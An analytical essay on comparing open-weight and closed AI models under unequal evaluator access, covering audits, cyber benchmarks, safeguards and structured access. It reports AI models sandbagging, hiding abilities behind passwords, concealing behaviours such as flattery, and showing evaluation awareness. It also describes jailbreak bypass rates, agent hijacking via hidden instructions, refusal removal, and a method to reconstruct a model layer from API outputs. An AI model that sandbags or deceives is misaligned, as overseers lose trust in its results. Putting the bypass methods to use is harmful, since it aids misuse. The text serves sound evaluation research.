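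In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave the same auditors two levels of access to models that might be sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, including some that were not sandbagging and two that underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret password. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, then another 80 hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how confident the auditors were that each model was sandbagging.

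| Model | Truth | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the auditors were right only about Oak, and partly by luck, since the test they found most suspicious was one on which Oak was not sandbagging. They considered Cedar the only model fit to deploy, but it had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked honest. Probes detected deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to innocent habits the other team had planted, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

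The auditors caught Cedar through fine-tuning, when its scores jumped after a single correct demonstration. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, fewer than random guessing would get on average. They ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles, which later analysis suggests would have exposed it. The second phase gave them more time as well as more access, so the access may not explain all of the improvement on Cedar.

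AuditBench is a larger test, and its results favour black-box tools. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Hidden behaviour found |
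|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Automated completion of raw text | 58.0% |
| Automated sampling of the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Automated answer prefixes | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

With white-box tools, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. It fell by three to four points on models with stronger training against confessing. In one model whose hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 with automated answer prefixes.

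These results may require more than ordinary API access. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) count a method as black-box if it only feeds in tokens and samples new ones, and this includes some methods that standard APIs don't support. An auditor has to bypass the usual chat format to make the model complete raw text or generate the user's side of a conversation. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, but a closed service may not allow it, which could limit its customers to the methods that found 31% to 36% of the behaviours. Some of the gap between 35.5% and 58.0% probably comes from automation, because the same tools did no better than chat when the agent had to write every prompt itself.

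Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it. When the models were asked direct questions, methods that wrote part of the conversation for them revealed the secret more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds. Reading activations helped less, partly because a model can refuse a question without using the secret.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, studied when readings from inside a model should help. Suppose an auditor has seen some questions and answers $D$ and the model's own explanation $V$, and has to predict its answer $Y$ to a new question $X$. Write $\mathrm{Acc}$ for the accuracy of the best possible auditor. Adding an internal reading $W$ can improve it by at most

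$$\mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

The term $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the answer beyond what the auditor already knows. If the model has explained itself fully and truthfully, $I$ may be zero. An ideal auditor would ignore a useless reading, so the gain can't be negative for them, but real auditors can be misled, as the honesty steering result shows.

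Zhong and colleagues tested this on 720 small models that each made yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. An auditing agent saw ten decisions and then predicted others.

| Model's explanation | Decisions alone | With the explanation | With the best internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| None trained | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

The best method for examining the model's internals used gradients to estimate how much each part of the input affected the decision. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, gave no reliable benefit.

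The results of all these benchmarks depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most ability, so Pando's results may understate how well it works. The training can also make tools look too good. In a first draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained two of their three kinds of model without unrelated conversations, which made white-box methods look unrealistically good on one of them. Neither AuditBench nor Pando can show how well the tools would work on a fault that developed during ordinary training.

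### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it requires no special tools, and a company could show it without releasing any weights. Someone who runs an open-weight model sees all of the reasoning because it is part of the text the model generates. Closed services often hide it or return only a summary. Michaelov and colleagues list hidden "thinking" among the components such a service may contain.

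Visible reasoning matters most in tests for deception, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. If the model first writes that the answer is false and then gives it anyway, the evaluator has much better evidence. Suppose two models each deceive the user in 40 out of 1,000 tests. For each model, the final answer reveals the deception in 10 cases, only the reasoning reveals it in another 20, and neither reveals it in the remaining 10. Evaluators who can read the first model's reasoning but not the second's will report 30 deceptions for the first and 10 for the second. They could make the comparison fairer by also scoring the first model on its final answers alone.

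Visible reasoning can also make a model look better than it is. Asked to count musical instruments, Cedar listed its steps and arrived at 8 instead of 11, which looked like a mistake a weaker model would make. In Pando, an auditor who read models' false explanations made slightly worse predictions than one who saw only their decisions. However, those models explained their decisions afterwards instead of reasoning beforehand.

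### Whether inspection makes a model look worse

If deeper access reveals more faults, outsiders may report more faults in a model they can inspect than in an equally faulty one they can't. This is an inference that the existing experiments test only indirectly. A direct test would give auditors different levels of access to the same models and count the real faults they found and the false ones they reported.

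AuditBench supports the inference for real faults, since tools that many closed services don't offer raised the success rate by up to 22.5 points. But deeper access can also produce false reports. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't exhibit, and the agent wasted time investigating it. In the sandbagging game, by contrast, deeper access reduced false suspicions. Before fine-tuning, the auditors suspected four of the five models, three of them wrongly. Afterwards they suspected three, two of them wrongly, as fine-tuning had helped them clear Maple. Feature analysis similarly helped clear Claude Opus 4.6 of inventing a cover story.

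The bias is therefore probably real for faults that rarely appear in ordinary conversation, but its size is unknown, and some models will benefit from inspection. The bias also depends on who inspects the model, because developers of closed models can use all these methods on their own weights. Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Apollo reports that some kinds of misaligned behaviour then increased. The system card for Mythos Preview also covers unspoken awareness of being graded in training transcripts, which Anthropic had because it trained the model. People who download an open-weight model usually don't get such transcripts.

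A developer that publishes such findings adds to its model's list of known faults, while a competitor that doesn't look for faults or doesn't publish them keeps a shorter list. Comparing models by their number of reported faults can therefore be unfair to a closed model too, if its developer is unusually open about what it found.

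## Comparing downloaded weights with a company's service

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during that time. Baptista and Chen, who also covered the launch, write that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so a downloaded copy ran without Z.ai's screening or monitoring. A test of the service in August and a test of the download in September would therefore have measured different systems, although both were called GLM-5.3.

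In most comparisons between open and closed models, evaluators test a downloaded copy of the open model and a complete service for the closed one. These are different kinds of object, so asking both the same questions doesn't make the comparison like for like.

### What can change in a closed service

The name of a closed model can refer to different systems over time, which Michaelov and colleagues call the versioning problem. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% when OpenAI replaced its March 2023 versions with new ones in June. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Some services also adapt to a user's past conversations, so two evaluators could get different behaviour on the same day.

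A leaderboard might test a new open model in November and list it beside a closed model's result from June. The June result may be for a system that customers can no longer use. The company may have since improved the model or added a filter that blocks part of the test, so a new test could give a higher or lower score.

Even if the service never changed, outsiders couldn't tell which part of it produced a given answer. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. The service may use tools such as search or a calculator. A hidden system prompt, which is text the company places before the user's message, can also affect the answer because language models react to small differences in wording. The method for picking each token from the model's probabilities can affect it too. Closed services generally don't disclose that method, and even those that let users adjust some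 settings don't offer fully repeatable output.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are sufficient for a reliable comparison between models, while closed models are suitable only in principle, if someone first solves both problems. A company could help by letting users choose an exact version and promising to keep it available, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that adequately assures users of this. With stable versions, researchers could at least compare closed services as complete products, though they couldn't say why one did better.

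That is a strict standard, but people often want a product comparison. A hospital choosing between two services mainly needs to know which gives better answers. It matters less whether the answers are better because of the model or a search tool.

### What can change in a downloaded model

Downloaded weights stay fixed, but whoever runs them must still choose the hardware, software and number format. According to Michaelov and colleagues, these choices are a substantial source of irreproducible results. They also affect closed models, but the company makes those choices and rarely reveals them.

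The number format matters because large models need a lot of memory. A model with 500 billion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 500 gigabytes at 8 bits. Storing the weights in fewer bits, called quantisation, involves rounding them. A common 8-bit format can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 1 and 2, so it stores a weight of 1.07 as 1.125. The usual 16-bit format stores it as about 1.0703. In practice, the software also rescales groups of weights to reduce the rounding error.

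Rounding probably won't change the answer to an easy question, because the most likely token is usually much more probable than the others. But when two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different. Long tasks have more points where this can cause a mistake. Suppose a hacking task takes 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts. If rounding lowers its reliability to 98.5% per step, it finishes only 22%.

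The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had to make these choices when it tested an earlier Z.ai model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that CAISI ran the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published results on a set of science questions and a mathematics competition to check for configuration errors and damage from quantisation.

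That check is good evidence that the servers were working properly, but weaker evidence about the effect of quantisation. If Z.ai had also used the 8-bit version for its published results, matching them would not show how much the rounding had lowered the scores. Both tests also consist of separate questions, whereas CAISI's exploit tasks allowed up to 300 messages each. Still, if customers normally get the 8-bit version, testing it is reasonable.

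Prompts can affect scores as much as hardware does. CAISI used a format that Z.ai recommends for mathematics questions, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. With the recommended format, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one competition test, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 97.1%. A 5–10% drop would have put GLM-5.2 at roughly 89% to 94%, behind Claude Opus 4.8.

Many evaluators lack the hardware to run the largest models, so they pay a hosting company. The host chooses the number format and may add a filter, as happened with MiMo V2.6 Pro in CyberDualEval. CAISI avoided Z.ai's API and outside hosts, and warns that tests through them might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

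Two official results for GLM-5.2 suggest how much the test set-up can affect a model's score. CAISI gave it 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building software exploits, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Later the same month, UK AISI and CAISI gave it 24% on the same benchmark in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. Neither document explains the difference. If the second measurement had a similar standard error, a difference this large would occur by chance only about one time in 20.

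An "open" model may not be open yet when evaluators test it. In the joint assessment, the institutes examined Kimi K3 before its developer released the weights, and the hosting arrangement limited them to some of their tests. They had to estimate its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

Mistakes in running an open model, such as using the wrong prompt format or rounding its weights too coarsely, are much more likely to lower its capability scores than to raise them. The effect on a safety test is harder to predict, because a badly configured model may refuse less often but may also give harmful answers that are less useful.

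### Two versions of Opus 4.8 in one assessment

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed American models accessed through cloud APIs. For the capability tests, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards off so that refusals would not hide what they could do. Their model-level safeguards stayed on, as did GLM-5.2's. CAISI did not test any version with its trained refusals removed, for example by abliteration.

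ExploitBench covers 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Each vulnerability has 16 flags to capture, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. CAISI reports the percentage of all flags captured.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
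|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

This comes close to a matched-access comparison of the models themselves. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights but did not fine-tune the model to raise its score. It gave every model the same number of messages per ExploitBench task, and no model had an outside filter. Refusals probably don't explain GLM-5.2's low score, because it never refused in a separate run of ten ExploitBench tasks. The American models' real lead would be even larger if trained refusals stopped some of their attempts.

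Michaelov and colleagues would point out that the American models may have hidden components. Quantisation might also have lowered GLM-5.2's score by a few points. But GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by almost 17 points and Mythos Preview by almost 36, so it would take a very large error on one side to explain the gap.

For the security and safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, with filters on. It added no filters to GLM-5.2, because someone who downloads the weights gets none. The results were mixed:

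- **Malicious cyber requests.** CAISI asked 30 openly malicious questions, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.
- **Building exploits.** GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which don't state a malicious purpose.
- **Sensitive biology.** GLM-5.2 answered far more of these questions than the American models, but fewer than the other Chinese models.
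- **Agent hijacking.** In these tests, an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar event or document. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Against an automated search for new attacks, it held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

The attacks on both sides used only text, so CAISI's access to the weights gave it no advantage. The comparison is still uneven because the American models had filters and GLM-5.2 did not. The American lead in biology and hijacking could therefore come from better training, the filters, or both.

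CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone can misuse a model, since they measure misuse through prompting alone. This matters most for GLM-5.2's refusals of malicious cyber requests. The released model is fairly resistant to public jailbreaks, but an attacker who runs it privately can remove the refusals.

"Opus 4.8" thus refers to an unfiltered model in one half of the assessment and a filtered service in the other. Someone who quotes its 38.1% on ExploitBench alongside its safeguard results describes a system that the public cannot use. With filters on, Opus 4.8 might score far below 38.1%, and perhaps below GLM-5.2's 21.4%. GLM-5.2 could therefore be more useful to an attacker even if the American models are more capable.

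### When refusals hide ability

Anthropic says it is standard for cybersecurity evaluations to run models without the cyber safeguards included at release. An evaluator who can't arrange access without those safeguards has to decide how to handle refusals.

Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of the tasks and succeeds on a share $c$ of those it attempts. If refusals count as failures, its score is $(1-r)c$. Its score without refusals could be anywhere in the range

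$$(1-r)c \;\le\; \text{ability} \;\le\; (1-r)c + r,$$

because it might have failed all the refused tasks or solved them all. For Claude Opus 5.5 on the safe requests in CyberDualEval, where $r$ was 62% and $c$ was 78%, the range runs from about 30% to 92%. The open-weight models' scores of 62% to 68% fall inside it, so the test can't show whether they were more capable.

Refusals also distort summary scores. CAISI combines its benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's capability $\theta_i$ and each task's difficulty $\delta_j$ from

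$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that model $i$ solves task $j$. On its charts, 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success. Imagine a model that can solve half of a set of equally difficult tasks, so its odds are 1 to 1. If a filter blocks a fifth of the tasks at random, it solves 40%, and its odds fall to 2 to 3. It loses $400\log_{10}(1.5)$, or about 70 points, without becoming any less capable.

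Leaving out the refused tasks doesn't solve the problem, because filters tend to block the most dangerous tasks, which may also be the hardest. If so, the model's score on the remaining tasks would overstate its ability.

Retrying can help when the refusal comes from the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused a cyber task, mostly in reverse engineering, but that a few retries were enough to get past this. If a model refuses a task 80% of the time and each try is independent, there is a 67% chance that it will attempt the task at least once in five tries. Retrying is less likely to help with a filter, which will probably give the same result for the same request every time, and repeated violations may get the evaluator's account banned.

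### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own analysis of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They conclude that the lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but note that the model can also help defenders.

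Downloaded weights and a company's service allow different techniques. Outsiders can reword requests to both GLM-5.3 and Claude, but they can alter the weights of GLM-5.3 only. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. Users can always write the start of the model's answer themselves on a downloaded copy, but on Claude they can do so only if the API allows it. An attack that "did not succeed" on Claude may therefore have failed because the model refused, a filter stopped it, or the service didn't allow the technique.

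The word "safeguarded" can also cover filters outside the model, such as the cybersecurity classifiers that Anthropic launched with Claude Fable 5. The comparison therefore shows that an outsider could get forbidden help from GLM-5.3 with methods that didn't work on Claude, but not that Claude's trained refusals are stronger.

Anthropic is unusually well placed to compare Claude with GLM-5.3 because it has the weights of both models. It could run the same attacks on Claude with the classifiers off, then fine-tune both models identically and compare the results.

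Whether testers find a successful attack also depends on how many attacks they try and how strong those attacks are. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that both Claude models resisted most automated attacks but remained vulnerable to some stronger ones that adapted to their replies.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it had limited the release of its own Mythos Preview because, it said, such capabilities were dangerous. Evidence that an unprotected rival model had nearly caught up supports that decision and makes Anthropic's products look safer, so its findings about GLM-5.3 are worth checking against other sources.

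The other evidence on capability mostly agrees. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could easily produce. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on September 17 and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, which AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes as the firm's strongest result for an openly available model.

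Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own figures are consistent with this. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which is about two and a half times CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2. In the same announcement, Z.ai listed a score of 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.

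These ExploitBench figures can't be compared directly because Anthropic counts only complete exploits, while CAISI gives credit for every flag along the way. Anthropic's 56 successes in 410 attempts come to 14%, while CAISI gave the same model 57.2%. Comparing GLM-5.3's 12% from Anthropic with GLM-5.2's 21.4% from CAISI would therefore lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the newer model was worse.

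CyberDualEval independently supports the finding on safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused none of its 1,290 requests, even without a jailbreak. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, but the wording of the requests could explain the difference. CAISI's 30 questions stated a harmful purpose, while CyberDualEval and ExploitBench presented technical tasks. GLM-5.2 also accepted every ExploitBench task. An attacker can leave out the purpose, so refusals that depend on it provide little protection.

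### Does easier misuse mean more harm?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that GLM-5.3 reached the capability level that had caused alarm about Mythos Preview, but he disagrees about the consequences. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) quotes his earlier argument that little had visibly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. He had concluded that an accidental open release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends and the world would have been more or less fine.

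Lambert's main reason is that an exploit is only one part of an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still need to put such a site online and get people to visit it. Lambert also thinks open models help balance attack and defence.

A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. At the end of that month, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult adjustment. A quiet first month was weak evidence anyway, since attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims often don't know which tool an attacker used.

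Lambert's argument concerns how much real damage follows from Anthropic's bypass rates, and does not dispute the rates themselves. The damage depends on whether the difficulty of finding and building exploits is what limits attackers. If they mostly lack money, targets or ways to avoid arrest, a model that never refuses will add less harm than its test results suggest.

### How far open models lag

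AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performed about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched models from February, including Claude Opus 4.6, on 70 short cyber tasks, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

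The estimate of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the best open model in the study. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the main simulated attack, DeepSeek did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when it was released.

AISI used outside hosts for the open models and made no special effort to improve them, so it thinks it slightly underestimated their performance. Fine-tuning them for cyber tasks might have shortened their lag behind the closed models. AISI doesn't state whether the closed models' external safeguards were on. If filters blocked some tasks, the closed models would look weaker and the measured lag would be too short. Any such blocking probably didn't have a large effect, because CAISI, which turned the filters off, also matched GLM-5.2's cyber capability to that of Opus 4.6.

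Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per simulated attack. At the developers' advertised prices, such a run cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could pay for almost two GLM-5.2 runs or about 71 DeepSeek runs. A comparison at equal cost would favour the open models more, although extra runs don't help with a step that a model can never complete.

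Measuring the lag in months helps defenders, who want to know how long they have before anyone can download today's best capabilities. The lag is a weaker guide to which laboratory is ahead in research, because a company may keep a model to itself for months before releasing it. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Anthropic's test suggests that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview about five months after its announcement, a lag within AISI's range.

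| Comparison | Access to each side | Outside safeguards on closed models | Finding | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, capability | GLM-5.2's weights on CAISI's servers; American models through APIs | Off | 21.4% on ExploitBench, against 38.1% to 57.2% | The American models are better at building exploits when no filter stops them |
| CAISI, safeguards | Same, with text attacks only | On | GLM-5.2 accepted every exploit task and answered more biology questions | The public can get more help with sensitive biology from GLM-5.2 than from the American services |
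| Anthropic, safeguards | GLM-5.3, with open weights; Anthropic's own Claude models | On | Attacks worked 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on Claude | GLM-5.3 is easier to misuse than the Claude service, for reasons that may include Claude's filters |
| AISI, cyber lag | Open models through outside hosts; closed models through their developers | Not stated | GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind | The best open model matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on these cyber tests |

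## Giving outside evaluators deeper access to closed models

Comparisons would be fairer if the developers of closed models let evaluators do more than send prompts. The usual proposal is structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights and controls what an outsider can do with them. Toby Shevlane defined the term in 2022 as "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The controls were meant to stop people from using a system harmfully or getting around the restrictions by modifying or copying it.

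An ordinary API with rules of use fits that definition. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked how the same idea could serve researchers, who need more access than customers. They reviewed published papers and interviewed researchers. Some researchers had dropped plans because they couldn't access suitable models, and researchers often couldn't explain a result because they lacked information about the model's size or training. Evaluators could do much of their work at the time by sampling outputs, but researchers thought it was important to go beyond sampling.

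Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build "research APIs" for trusted users. These would offer logits, fine-tuning and a choice of sampling methods, and would clearly identify the model in use. Old versions would stay available, which would solve the versioning problem from the previous section. Researchers would also get families of models that differ in one respect, such as size, so they could check whether size alone might explain a gap between an open and a closed model.

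### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) separates three things evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines them into three levels, each including everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, with filters on or off; versions without refusal training; snapshots from training; raw written reasoning | Adds unfiltered fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling, and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning with any loss function, and the filters themselves |
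| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, how the filters work, statements about internal tests | Adds tool and sampling settings, and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

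AL1 counts as black-box access, but it gives an evaluator far more access than a customer gets. With AL1, CyberDualEval could have switched off OpenAI's filters and measured how often GPT-6 Astra itself refuses.

One kind of access can partly make up for another. For example, log-probabilities let an evaluator who is short of time get a precise estimate from fewer samples. But a hidden backdoor may be very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the whole training dataset.

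### What the rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the word. It lists three standards that such access might meet: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. *Expanding External Access* matches these to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

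The Code is more specific in places, calling 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. It also says evaluation teams should receive the system prompt, training data and past results where relevant to the test. For monitoring after release, outside evaluators must get the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations, along with the models' written reasoning. The mapping infers from this that evaluators should have the same access during full risk assessments. That inference seems reasonable because the security risk is about the same, but a company could dispute it.

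The label "best practice" is also slightly odd for AL1, because few evaluators have had close to 20 business days. AL2 is closer to existing practice than it looks. Companies have at various times offered fine-tuning, sampling controls and log-probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, along with the filters' scores. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted AL3's white-box access on a closed model.

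Two American state laws require less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 after the governor and legislators agreed to bring it close to the California law, also relies mainly on disclosure. Neither law gives evaluators a right to any particular kind of access.

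### Five ways in

**Versions without refusals or filters** are the easiest to provide, since companies often have them already. With them, an evaluator can tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. CyberDualEval would then have reported a single score for Claude Opus 5.5 instead of a wide range. AISI and CAISI have had part of this access. In the cyber tests described earlier, they ran closed American models without system-level safeguards. A "helpful-only" version would also lack the refusals trained into the model.

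The danger of deeper access is that a dishonest evaluator, or someone who steals an honest evaluator's credentials, could misuse it. METR's *Updates* page reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026. The key only worked for public models, so the thieves gained only access they could have bought. Losing a key to an unrestricted model would have been much more serious.

**Giving vetted users log-probabilities** would allow the measurements that text-only services rule out, provided evaluators can get the probabilities of text they supply themselves. The model already computes these numbers, so providing them takes little extra computation.

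These values can reveal a model's hidden width, as described earlier, but a quota on how many an evaluator can retrieve would help. To detect a width of 4,096 by the simple rank method, an attacker needs a table with at least 4,097 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million values. An evaluator can measure perplexity on a million-token text with a million values. A quota between those figures would allow the measurement and block that version of the attack.

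**An API for white-box operations** would do the most to close the access gap. The evaluator submits a prompt and an operation, such as applying a probe, computing a gradient or fine-tuning a temporary copy. The company's software checks that the operation is on an approved list, runs it on the company's servers and sends back the result, so the weights never leave the company. Evaluators could then run the same attacks on an open and a closed model and estimate $R(C,W)$, the closed model's result under full access. The company would have to build and maintain the API, and someone would have to review requests for new operations.

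What could leak depends on the results it returns. Take the last layer of a model, which turns a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers into logits $z = Wh$. If the service returns both $h$ and $z$ for 4,096 suitable prompts, the evaluator can make them the columns of two matrices, $H$ and $Z$, and recover the entire layer:

$$W = ZH^{-1}$$

Returning a single probe score for each prompt could be much safer, but the company would have to limit the probes as well as the prompts. Otherwise, an evaluator who can design probes could make one that reads only the first entry of $h$, another that reads only the second, and so on until 4,096 probes had revealed the whole vector. The company could also cap the amount of data it lets out. For a 500-gigabyte model, a one-gigabyte cap would release at most 0.2% of an uncompressed copy.

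**Secure enclaves** are protected areas of a computer that even its owner can't read. The company loads the weights, the evaluator loads the test, and only the agreed results come out. Evaluators can keep a test secret when they run it on a downloaded model, but to test a closed model they normally have to send the questions to its developer, who could train the next version on them. Enclaves remove this inequality. They still need all parties online at the same time, and *Expanding External Access* considers privacy tools of this kind too inefficient for reliable use at scale. Enclaves can also leak information through side channels, such as the time a computation takes.

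**On-site work** suits information that a company won't send out. Evaluators at the company's office could search the training data for benchmark questions, which would give far better evidence of contamination than the probability tests described earlier. They could also read unpublished internal results. The company has to screen and supervise visitors and make staff available. Even if documents stay in the building, evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

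### How likely are leaks?

Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, have tried to map these dangers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project, which did not cover open models or government evaluators.

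The framework rates how much each kind of access contributes to risks such as model theft, jailbreaks and accidental exposure. Permission to change a model's internals has the highest ratings overall, while ordinary queries and access to evaluation results have the lowest. Queries still rate high for jailbreaks, and they rate medium for theft because someone can train a copy on a model's answers. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative.

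Some of these risk ratings look too high for a well-run evaluation. The framework rates write access as high risk for "model manipulation", which includes planting backdoors. But an evaluator who fine-tunes a temporary copy can't affect the model that customers use, and the framework recommends keeping fine-tuning in a sandbox.

Most of its real examples did not involve evaluators either. One concerns a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets, and another concerns the theft of access tokens from a chatbot supplier. The closest case is LLaMA, which Meta sent to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. This is a good argument against giving weights to vetted people, which structured access is designed to avoid.

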